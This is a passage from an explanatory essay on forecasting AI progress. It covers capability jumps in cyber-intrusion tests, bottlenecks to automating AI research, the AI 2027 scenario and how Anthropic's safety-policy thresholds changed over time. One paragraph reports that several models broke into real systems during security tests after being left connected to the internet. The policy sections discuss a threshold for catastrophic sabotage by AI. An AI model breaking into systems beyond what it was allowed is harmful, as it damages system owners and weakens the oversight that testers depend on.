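whatever the number of steps. Suppose Sol was merely unlucky and its true success rate was 20%, while GPT-6 Astra was lucky and its true rate was 80%. Errors per step would still have had to fall about sevenfold from one model to the other. AISI observed something that may have helped. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it hadn't seen models do in its ranges before. A model that can investigate why something failed has a much better chance of recovering from its mistakes.

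### When boundaries are real

An ability may improve smoothly while its consequences change suddenly. A proof with one false step isn't valid, and an intruder who completes 31 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones doesn't get the data. All-or-nothing scoring is right for anyone who cares about the finished result. Some ordinary work has a similar threshold. If an AI completes a long job correctly 60% of the time, someone has to check every job, but at 99.9% an employer might decide to stop checking.

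New training methods can also change the pace of improvement. Caballero and colleagues describe progress as several power laws joined at break points, in which case some jumps would be real changes in the trend. In late 2024, developers introduced reasoning models, which they trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AISI measures its recent, faster trend in cyber capabilities from that point. AI that automates AI research could change the pace again.

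*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes an AI Impacts study of sudden jumps across 37 technological trends. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate arrived at once. For example, if the record bridge length had been growing by two meters a year and a new bridge beat the trend by 200 meters, that would be a 100-year jump. The researchers found ten jumps that were clearly over 100 years and five more of between ten and 100 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts 53 smaller or less robust jumps in all. This is good evidence that large jumps happen, but it can't show how often, because the researchers went looking for them.

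Whether progress in missiles looks sudden also depends on the measure. One trend AI Impacts (2015) examined is the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic. The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missile, raised it to about 10,000 knots in 1957, roughly 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. But Germany's V-2 rocket had already reached about 3,000 knots in the 1940s, with a range of around 200 miles. Because it couldn't cross the ocean, it scores zero on this measure, much like a sum with one wrong digit under exact matching. Anyone following the speed and range of rockets would have had some warning, though the jump was still real for people across the Atlantic.

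### A test for sudden progress

When a model suddenly passes a test, a forecaster can check whether a continuous measure of the same ability also jumped. The measure should give partial credit, use the same tasks for every model, and include enough attempts to detect a low success rate. Testing intermediate models also helps. The forecaster can then express the rise as AI Impacts does, in terms of how long the same improvement would have taken at the earlier pace.

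If the continuous measure stayed on trend, the sudden pass probably came from how the test is scored. In that case, the forecaster can extrapolate the continuous measure and estimate what level a pass requires. If the continuous measure also jumped, the old trend is now a poor basis for forecasts, and it's worth finding out what changed in the model or its training.

It's best to choose the measure in advance, because afterwards someone can usually find a scale that makes progress look smooth. The measure also has to track the ability being forecast. A model's loss on general text can fall steadily without indicating when the model will be able to add four-digit numbers.

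AISI had such a measure for cyber ability in early 2026, the length of task (in human expert time) that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its researchers estimated the doubling time of this length at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar acceleration in a separate study by Lyptus Research, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. So the first full success on The Last Ones came with a real jump in ability, even though the step counts had given some warning.

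The size of that jump is uncertain because the tasks had become too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest would take 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. By the time GPT-6 Astra was attempting Zero Energy, the measure could show little of any further jump. AISI could learn more by running older models on Zero Energy and recording how far each one gets, though partial credit is harder to define on a network with no intended route.

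## Predicting effects on jobs and AI research from a milestone

A real jump in AI's ability doesn't guarantee an equal jump in its effects, because jobs and research projects consist of many tasks, and people still have to do the ones that AI can't. The last of a full stage account's four assumptions is that effects on work, safety or power follow once AI crosses a boundary. A forecaster who accepts this assumption will predict the same date for a milestone and its consequences.

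The usual way to estimate the effect is Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument behind it in 1967. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and AI does a share $f$ of the work $s$ times faster. That share now takes $f/s$, while the rest still takes $1-f$, so

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If AI does 80% of the work 20 times faster, the job takes 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24 of its former time, a speed-up of about 4.2. A five-day job now takes 1.2 days, one of which is spent on work the AI doesn't do. Making the AI another ten times faster would raise the speed-up only to 4.9, and even an infinitely fast AI couldn't raise it above 5. Extending the original AI to 90% of the work would raise it to 6.9. Once AI is much faster than people at most of a job, the time the job takes depends far more on the part that hasn't sped up than on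 any further improvement in the rest.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, which they usually don't. If programming becomes nearly free, a researcher might write elaborate software to avoid an expensive experiment, and the speed-up would be larger than the formula predicts. Or the researcher might produce a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before, so output would rise much more than its value does.

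### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hospitals are still short of radiologists. American training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, according to the magazine Works in Progress. In the same year, the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. US regulators had already cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology by then.

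Hinton was roughly right about the ability itself. Within a few years, AI could match radiologists in tests at spotting certain conditions, although it often did worse on scans from hospitals outside its training data. His larger mistake was to conclude that if AI could read scans, fewer radiologists would be needed. When researchers timed radiologists at three hospitals, reading images took up only 36% of their working time. They spent the rest on things like supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. So even if AI read every scan instantly, a radiologist would get through work only about 1.56 times as fast (1/0.64).

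The number of jobs also depends on how much work there is:

$$\text{change in radiologists needed} = \frac{\text{growth in demand}}{\text{growth in productivity}}.$$

If demand for radiologists' work grew by 5% a year, it would be 1.63 times as high after ten years. Hospitals with instant scan-reading would then need about 4% more radiologists than before (1.63/1.56 ≈ 1.04). AI may itself increase demand, because doctors order more scans when results are quick and cheap.

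Hospitals are far from reading scans instantly, since a radiologist usually still checks the images. If AI makes reading 1.5 times faster, the radiologist's whole job gets only about 1.14 times faster. Some obstacles have little to do with AI's ability, such as who is liable for a missed tumor and whether an insurer will pay for a scan that no doctor has read.

Hinton told the Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may be right about the direction, because the same formula gives a very different result if AI also takes over the other 64% of the job. But following his advice to stop training radiologists in 2016 would have done harm. An American doctor needs about five years after medical school to become a radiologist, so new ones would have stopped arriving around 2021.

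### AI 2027's chain of milestones

Many forecasts of AI's effect on AI research describe a chain of milestones, each of which speeds up the work needed to reach the next. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company automates its own research during 2027 and has a superintelligence by the end of that year. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

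The numbers behind the chain come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). Its first milestone is a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming for AI research as well as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies for every human researcher, each working 30 times faster than that engineer. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole research job, including choosing which experiments to run. A superintelligent AI researcher is much better than the best human at that job, and an artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

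Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would take to cross each gap between milestones without AI's help or more computing power. They then divided that time by how much they expected AI to speed up the work.

| Milestone | Human time to the next one | Acceleration of research | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years | 5 times | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | August 2027 |
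| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 times | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | – | 2,000 times | December 2027 |

The human times add up to 118 years, but the scenario fits them into nine months. The acceleration also grows while the AI crosses each gap. If it rises by a steady percentage from $a$ at the start of a gap to $b$ at the end, then a gap that would take people $H$ years takes

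$$T = H \cdot \frac{1/a - 1/b}{\ln(b/a)}.$$

This gives about 0.40 years for the first gap, 0.30 for the second and 0.16 for the third. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation gave medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. Their first figure is a little lower partly because they allowed a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher.

They supposed that a superhuman coder would speed up programming about 100 times, but expected research as a whole to go only about five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. Most of that gain would come from using computers better. With programming so fast, a company could give all its computing power to its best project for a while, run smaller experiments, and catch bugs before they waste a run.

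The forecast is extremely uncertain. For the last gap, the 80% interval for the human time runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Even assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, the interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, so remembering only "December 2027" leaves out most of the forecast.

### When a milestone arrives for only some tasks

A hypothetical example shows why partial automation matters so much. Suppose that people alone would take 4, 10 and 20 years to cross three successive gaps between milestones, and that AI makes research 5, 20 and 100 times faster in those gaps, respectively. Crossing all three then takes 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.5 years.

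Suppose the first milestone arrives for only 60% of research work, and the other 40% continues at human speed. By the bottleneck formula, research goes 1.9 times faster during the first gap instead of five times, so that gap takes 2.1 years. If the later milestones still arrive in full, the total rises to 2.8 years. But if some work stays at human speed throughout, the total rises much more.

| Share of work left at human speed | First gap | Second gap | Third gap | Total |
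|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10% | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 4.3 years | 8.1 years | 14.5 years |

If a tenth of the work is not automated, the total time more than triples, and the third gap goes from the quickest to cross to the slowest. Anyone who predicts very rapid progress at the end is therefore also predicting that almost none of the work will stay at human speed.

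Critics of AI 2027 have objected that the parts of research that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. For research to go 250 times faster, those parts can't exceed 0.4% of the original work, or about ten minutes of a 40-hour week. For 2,000 times, they can't exceed about one minute. Kokotajlo and Lifland can reply that a superhuman AI researcher, by definition, does everything a human researcher does, so no human work remains. The bottleneck is then the computers. They think a sufficiently good researcher could get around this by choosing far better experiments, and that AI could eventually be at least a thousand times better at choosing them than people are now.

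The evidence for such large numbers is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and they extrapolated from there to abilities no human has. They had also used a list of separate advantages to estimate that the superhuman coder would speed up research 5.8 times. The same method gave 417 times for the superhuman researcher. They thought this was too high and settled on 25, close to the results of two survey-based methods. They were open about the discrepancy, but it is also a reason to doubt the 5.8 estimate, which came from the same method.

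The forecast of the first milestone also drew criticism. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* relied partly on extrapolating the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Critics pointed out that one version of the curve reached infinitely long tasks within a few years almost regardless of where it started. Lifland revised his model after the criticism, which lengthened his timelines somewhat. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* credits AI 2027 with the most extensive explanation yet of how transformative AI could arise, but lists four requirements that would all have to be met for its short timeline to be right.

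### How the forecast has changed

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast and found that measurable progress during 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. The estimated speedup of research from AI was behind the forecast, mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

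By then the team had also replaced its model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, in large part because the team now expected less acceleration from partial automation before that point.

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, a slightly weaker standard than a superhuman coder. The standard is met once a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

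In August 2026 AI Futures Project regraded progress at 70–90% of AI 2027's pace and began to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. If the current speed-up is $u$, the speed-up at full automation is $U$, and $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$d \cdot \log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}.$$

Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. Reaching 20 would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the team calculated from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would take 15 months. The method usefully treats automation as gradual, but it relies on people's estimates of their own productivity. In a randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use the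 AI tools of early 2025.

The largest change came less than three months later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was a new estimate by METR, which they took to mean that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times faster. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

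Within a year, the same people moved their forecasts later by several years and then earlier again, both times largely because of how much they thought incomplete automation was speeding up research. This speedup is therefore worth measuring closely, but the revisions are also a reason not to put much weight on any date that depends on it, including the latest ones.

### Automation that rises task by task

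In a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, AI takes over cognitive tasks a few at a time as companies use more computing power and better algorithms. Each newly automated task frees people and money for the remaining ones, which speeds up the next round of automation. The model has no superhuman coder and no point at which research suddenly becomes automatic. Davidson's best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them.

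A forecaster can use this kind of model to ask what AI will do to research while it is still bad at some of the tasks, which is the situation that a chain of milestones tends to skip over. But gradual automation doesn't imply gradual effects. The bottleneck formula gives these speed-ups if AI does each automated task 20 times faster than people:

| Share of research automated | Speed-up |
|---|---|
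| 20% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 1.6 |
| 60% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 4.2 |
| 90% | 6.9 |
| 95% | 10.3 |
| 100% | 20 |

Automating the first 40% of the work hardly changes the pace, while automating the last 5% nearly doubles it. People who expect a sharp change near full automation therefore have a reasonable argument, even if no single ability arrives suddenly. Small effects so far are also weak evidence that later effects will be small. Davidson's model is more complicated because it allows people to shift their effort to the remaining tasks and includes feedback from the acceleration into further automation.

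The table can also help planners choose warning signs. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. At exactly 50%, the formula gives at most a doubling of speed, so that trigger could give useful warning before the speedup becomes steep, while waiting for full automation would give none. METR (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, saying its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

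### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Someone who had treated "AI writes most of the code" as a milestone would have expected a much larger speedup.

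On November 29, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His statement and the October report could both be right. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the last, and AI makes researchers 1.5 times as productive, progress continues at the old rate. AI would be a major factor in the gains, since progress would have slowed without it, but the index wouldn't show any acceleration. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing work too recent for the October report, and executives have commercial reasons to sound impressive.

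METR found a larger effect at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses unpublished company data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Lorica (2026) summarizes the investigation in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined training compute, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

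Lorica points out that the estimate depends on the method. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the estimate covered only well-defined tasks. The Remote Labor Index shows that AI abilities can be at a very different level on other kinds of work.

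Still, METR's result fits the bottleneck formula well. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–24. In April its staff estimated, on average, that AI made their coding about four times faster. Yet on Lifland and colleagues' reading of METR, AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.7 by November. Some of the extra code is probably longer than it needs to be or not very useful, and faster coding doesn't provide more computers to run experiments on.

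Counting output may also overstate the time AI saves. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had language models estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

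The evidence supports a moderate acceleration at one company much better than it supports an explosion or no effect. Google DeepMind may have used AI less effectively, or its index may be worse at detecting a change. But AI hadn't yet fully automated research at either company, so neither result directly tests what AI 2027 predicts for a superhuman researcher.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

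The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the fourth assumption. In "AGI is not a milestone", an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. It was obvious that the first bomb had worked, and its use had immediate consequences. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor immediately consequential. They argue that businesses and governments would learn nothing about what to do next from a company's announcement that it had built AGI.

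The main economic argument against such predictions is that useful technology spreads slowly. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganize their work, and governments have to change laws. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy. As AI makes some tasks cheap, people also move to tasks that it can't yet do, so the work covered by a definition such as "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" keeps changing. Whether AI meets that definition depends on how society uses it as well as on the AI itself. AI Snake Oil gives the example of a medical researcher, whose job AI can't fully do unless people allow it to run large experiments on patients.

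In discussing danger, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what people allow it to affect. An AI that can write difficult software gains power only when someone gives it, for example, a bank account or permission to change a company's systems unsupervised. They expect businesses to have good reasons to keep control, backed by regulation where necessary. This part of the argument seems weaker after 2026, when several companies' models broke into real systems during security tests because their testers had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. These incidents show that people can grant power by accident, and a very capable system can do more with it.

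The best reply to their economic argument is that an AI company can use its own model the day it finishes training, with no outside customers to persuade, whereas a hospital may take years to adopt a new tool. If the model could do AI research, it might quickly remove the weaknesses that had kept it from being useful elsewhere. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra debates this possibility with Narayanan. She worries that companies will use AI almost entirely to build better AI, so that the rest of the world sees little change until very capable systems suddenly appear. She also points out that AI taking over every job is the wrong test for danger, because criminals don't have to wait for regulators and the first harmful use could come long before then.

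Narayanan replies that some learning has to happen in real organizations. An AI that books travel or runs a shop has to learn by making mistakes, which takes time, and customers won't tolerate many mistakes. He says evidence that training on games, code and simulations transfers well to such work would count against his view. The two sides therefore have a testable disagreement about how many of AI's remaining weaknesses researchers can fix inside the data center. AI evidently needed little feedback from outside the data center to improve at mathematics, but finding out whether a business strategy works usually takes a lot.

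In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind think AI progress could keep accelerating, and that AI could help improve itself in many ways before it fully automates research, for example by producing better training data. They also expect obstacles to slow this growth eventually, though nobody knows when. They suggest that if progress does accelerate, society may go through a series of large changes rather than a single one when AGI arrives.

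Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit, because of the cost of computing and the need for data from the real world, but they accept that they could be wrong and call for early warning systems. They argue that AGI is the wrong thing to watch for, because a system could meet a definition of AGI while being nowhere near able to improve itself, or could be close to improving itself without meeting the definition. This argument is the most convincing part of their case, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion could accept it too.

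Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if outsiders looked inside AI companies and saw AI making decisions at the level of a team leader, handling purchases and moving significant sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. METR has now looked inside Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It found faster progress, which is less than Cotra described, but saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR also thinks Anthropic's models from mid-July may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

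## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

The automated-research threshold that METR thought Anthropic might have crossed is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for preventing catastrophes. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar policies. All three use a version of the fourth assumption, that consequences follow once AI crosses a boundary. This assumption often fails as a prediction, but in a safety policy it is a promise, and the company can make it true by doing what it said it would do when the boundary is crossed.

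### How an if-then commitment works

People in the field call this kind of promise an if-then commitment: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then the company will protect it in a certain way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains a typical example, with four parts:

1. **A threat.** Someone with a basic scientific education uses AI to make a weapon that could kill a great many people.
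2. **A capability threshold.** The model can significantly help such a person obtain or make, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic called this threshold CBRN-3.
3. **A test.** Researchers compare what attackers could achieve with full use of the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. They assume the attackers have money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge.
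4. **A required safeguard.** Anthropic must make misuse hard even for persistent attackers, and must stop criminals from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). These measures form the ASL-3 standard.

If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it, and also check that the next level of safeguards wasn't necessary. It applied this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards though it hadn't established that the model could substantially help someone build a weapon.

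If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive, because nobody has to forecast a date. Someone who thinks it is twenty years away loses little by promising safeguards for it, while someone who expects it next year gets a promise that will soon apply. But the company still assumes that it will recognize the dangerous ability in time and be able to provide the safeguard when needed.

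### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic has revised its thresholds in nearly every version of the policy.

| Version | Date | Main change to levels or thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | ASLs number both models and the safeguards they need |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | ASLs number only safeguards, and separate capability thresholds trigger them |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A second weapons threshold, and two thresholds for AI research instead of one |
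| 2.2 | May 2025 | Fewer kinds of attacker that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Arguments about risk replace ASLs for future models |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer definition of the automated-research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | None (the changes concern outside oversight) |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
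| 3.4 | July 2026 | Another revision of the automated-research threshold |

In the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), an AI Safety Level (ASL) was very close to a stage. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that each level of capability came with required safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A model belonged to ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low level of autonomy.

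Those are quite different abilities, and in October 2024 Anthropic decided to treat them differently. It concluded that autonomy at the level it had first considered wouldn't require ASL-3 safeguards, and it turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. It also stopped using ASLs to classify models.

This corrected a bundling error, but the old numbering still caused some confusion because the threshold numbers didn't match the ASL numbers. In version 2.2, AI R&D-4 (an AI that can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic) triggered ASL-3 security, and AI R&D-5 (a dramatic acceleration of AI progress) triggered at least ASL-4 security.

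In March 2025 Anthropic, whose policy began with numbered levels, also dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. It explained in its change log that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", which is a direct rejection of bundling.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), AI Safety Levels (ASLs) describe only the safeguards that the company already has. Anthropic had found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", so the policy now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk and which attackers the argument has to cover.

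Version 3.0 also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that automates research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by powerful states couldn't use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own, so it plans to run ambitious security projects, monitor its AI development closely and publish reports.

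One of the new thresholds depends on how people use a model as well as on its abilities. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, so that they could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. The same model could be below the threshold in a customer-service department and above it in an AI company's research department.

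Later versions kept this structure. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold referred to AI that could "significantly help" a well-supported team. The new one refers to AI that can replace scarce expertise, so that such a team wouldn't need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The new wording is easier to picture, but it isn't obviously easier to test. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

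### The zone of ambiguity

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its capability levels had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example is biology, where models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough to make a strong argument that the risk was high either, since a model can answer difficult questions about laboratory work without being able to guide a beginner through months of it. Anthropic calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

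Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, the obvious way to resolve the ambiguity, but says the results were ambiguous too, especially because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

A randomized trial from the summer of 2025 shows how this can happen. In the trial, 153 beginners attempted a series of virology tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core series. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled estimate put its chance of success on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. A larger trial would narrow the range, but its results would still apply to old models.

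Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for AI research. As a shortcut, it originally assumed that a model that couldn't do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours couldn't replace a junior researcher. This assumption about order is safe because such tasks are part of the job, but it can only show that a model hasn't reached the threshold. Once models could do those tasks, someone had to judge whether they could do the rest of the job.

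In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the junior-researcher threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold.

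This kind of uncertainty is more dangerous when safeguards are expensive, because a company that isn't sure whether it has crossed a threshold then has a stronger reason to conclude that it hasn't. Anthropic doesn't seem to have reasoned this way about ASL-3, whose safeguards it could afford and adopted as a precaution. The incentive would have been stronger at higher levels. A RAND report on protecting model weights, which Anthropic cites, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". If a threshold had required security like that, a company that declared it had crossed the threshold would have had to stop work indefinitely.

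Anthropic says it could have solved this by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It had made a smaller change in that direction with version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4 and removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model. The argument is reasonable, but relaxing the requirement just before it applied invites suspicion.

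### How much of this was the fault of stages

Anthropic gives three reasons for restructuring its policy: the zone of ambiguity, an "anti-regulatory political climate", and safeguards that one company would find very hard to achieve alone. We can judge how far numbered stages were to blame by imagining that Anthropic had instead written a separate, unnumbered rule for each danger.

The weak tests would still have been a problem under a separate rule about biological weapons. That rule would also have needed some way to tell whether a model can help a beginner build one, and laboratory trials would have been just as slow. But a sharp threshold makes weak tests a bigger problem, because a small error can switch a whole set of safeguards on or off.

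Competition would also have been a problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This argument applies to any unilateral pause, whatever triggers it.

Some faults in Anthropic's 2023 policy did come from dividing AI progress into stages. Without its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), Anthropic would have had no reason to treat a small degree of autonomy like help with weapons, or to attach one list of controls to a whole level. It also left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. Because the levels were numbered, readers could easily assume that somebody had worked out what the higher ones meant.

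Anthropic had hoped that crossing an important threshold would create agreement about the danger, so that it could show its evidence to governments and other companies and they would act too. This again assumed that consequences would follow automatically, and they did not. Anthropic now says that government action isn't "happening organically as AI becomes more capable or crosses certain thresholds". Better tests might have made the case more persuasive, but in a political climate that favors competition over safety, even good evidence might not have led to action.

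All of this is Anthropic's own account of why it changed its policy. A pause would also have hurt its rapidly growing business, and companies are likely to give more weight to reasons that don't reflect badly on them.

### What a flexible policy gives up

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, published a more personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the day the company released version 3.0. He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. Version 2.2 includes this warning in a footnote. But Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

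The main argument for hard commitments is that a company can nearly always find a reason to think its next release is acceptable. A sharp threshold lets employees and outsiders point to the moment when the company should have stopped. If the policy relies on an overall judgement instead, the risk can rise a little with every report without any one report marking the point where it became too high.

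Hard commitments also seem to have worked when they were specific. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous content to comply with the ASL-3 standard. If the standard had been only an aspiration, Anthropic might have prioritized more profitable projects over the filters.

On the other hand, a promise to do something impossible doesn't constrain a company much, because the company will rewrite it. Anthropic hopes to preserve some of the old pressure through public goals that it grades itself. One goal was to be at least as good at finding ways around its weapons filters as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence that public goals can motivate safety work, though a goal that forced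 Anthropic to delay a valuable product would be a harder test.

### Crossing the automated-research threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

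Doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly gain, because two years of gains would multiply together in one. If computing power and algorithms each make training three times as effective in a year, the total gain is ninefold. At double the rate, it would be $9^2$, or 81-fold. Version 2.2 used a fixed baseline, the average for 2018 to 2024, which Anthropic estimated at 35-fold a year. Doubling that rate would have required a gain of about a thousandfold in one year.

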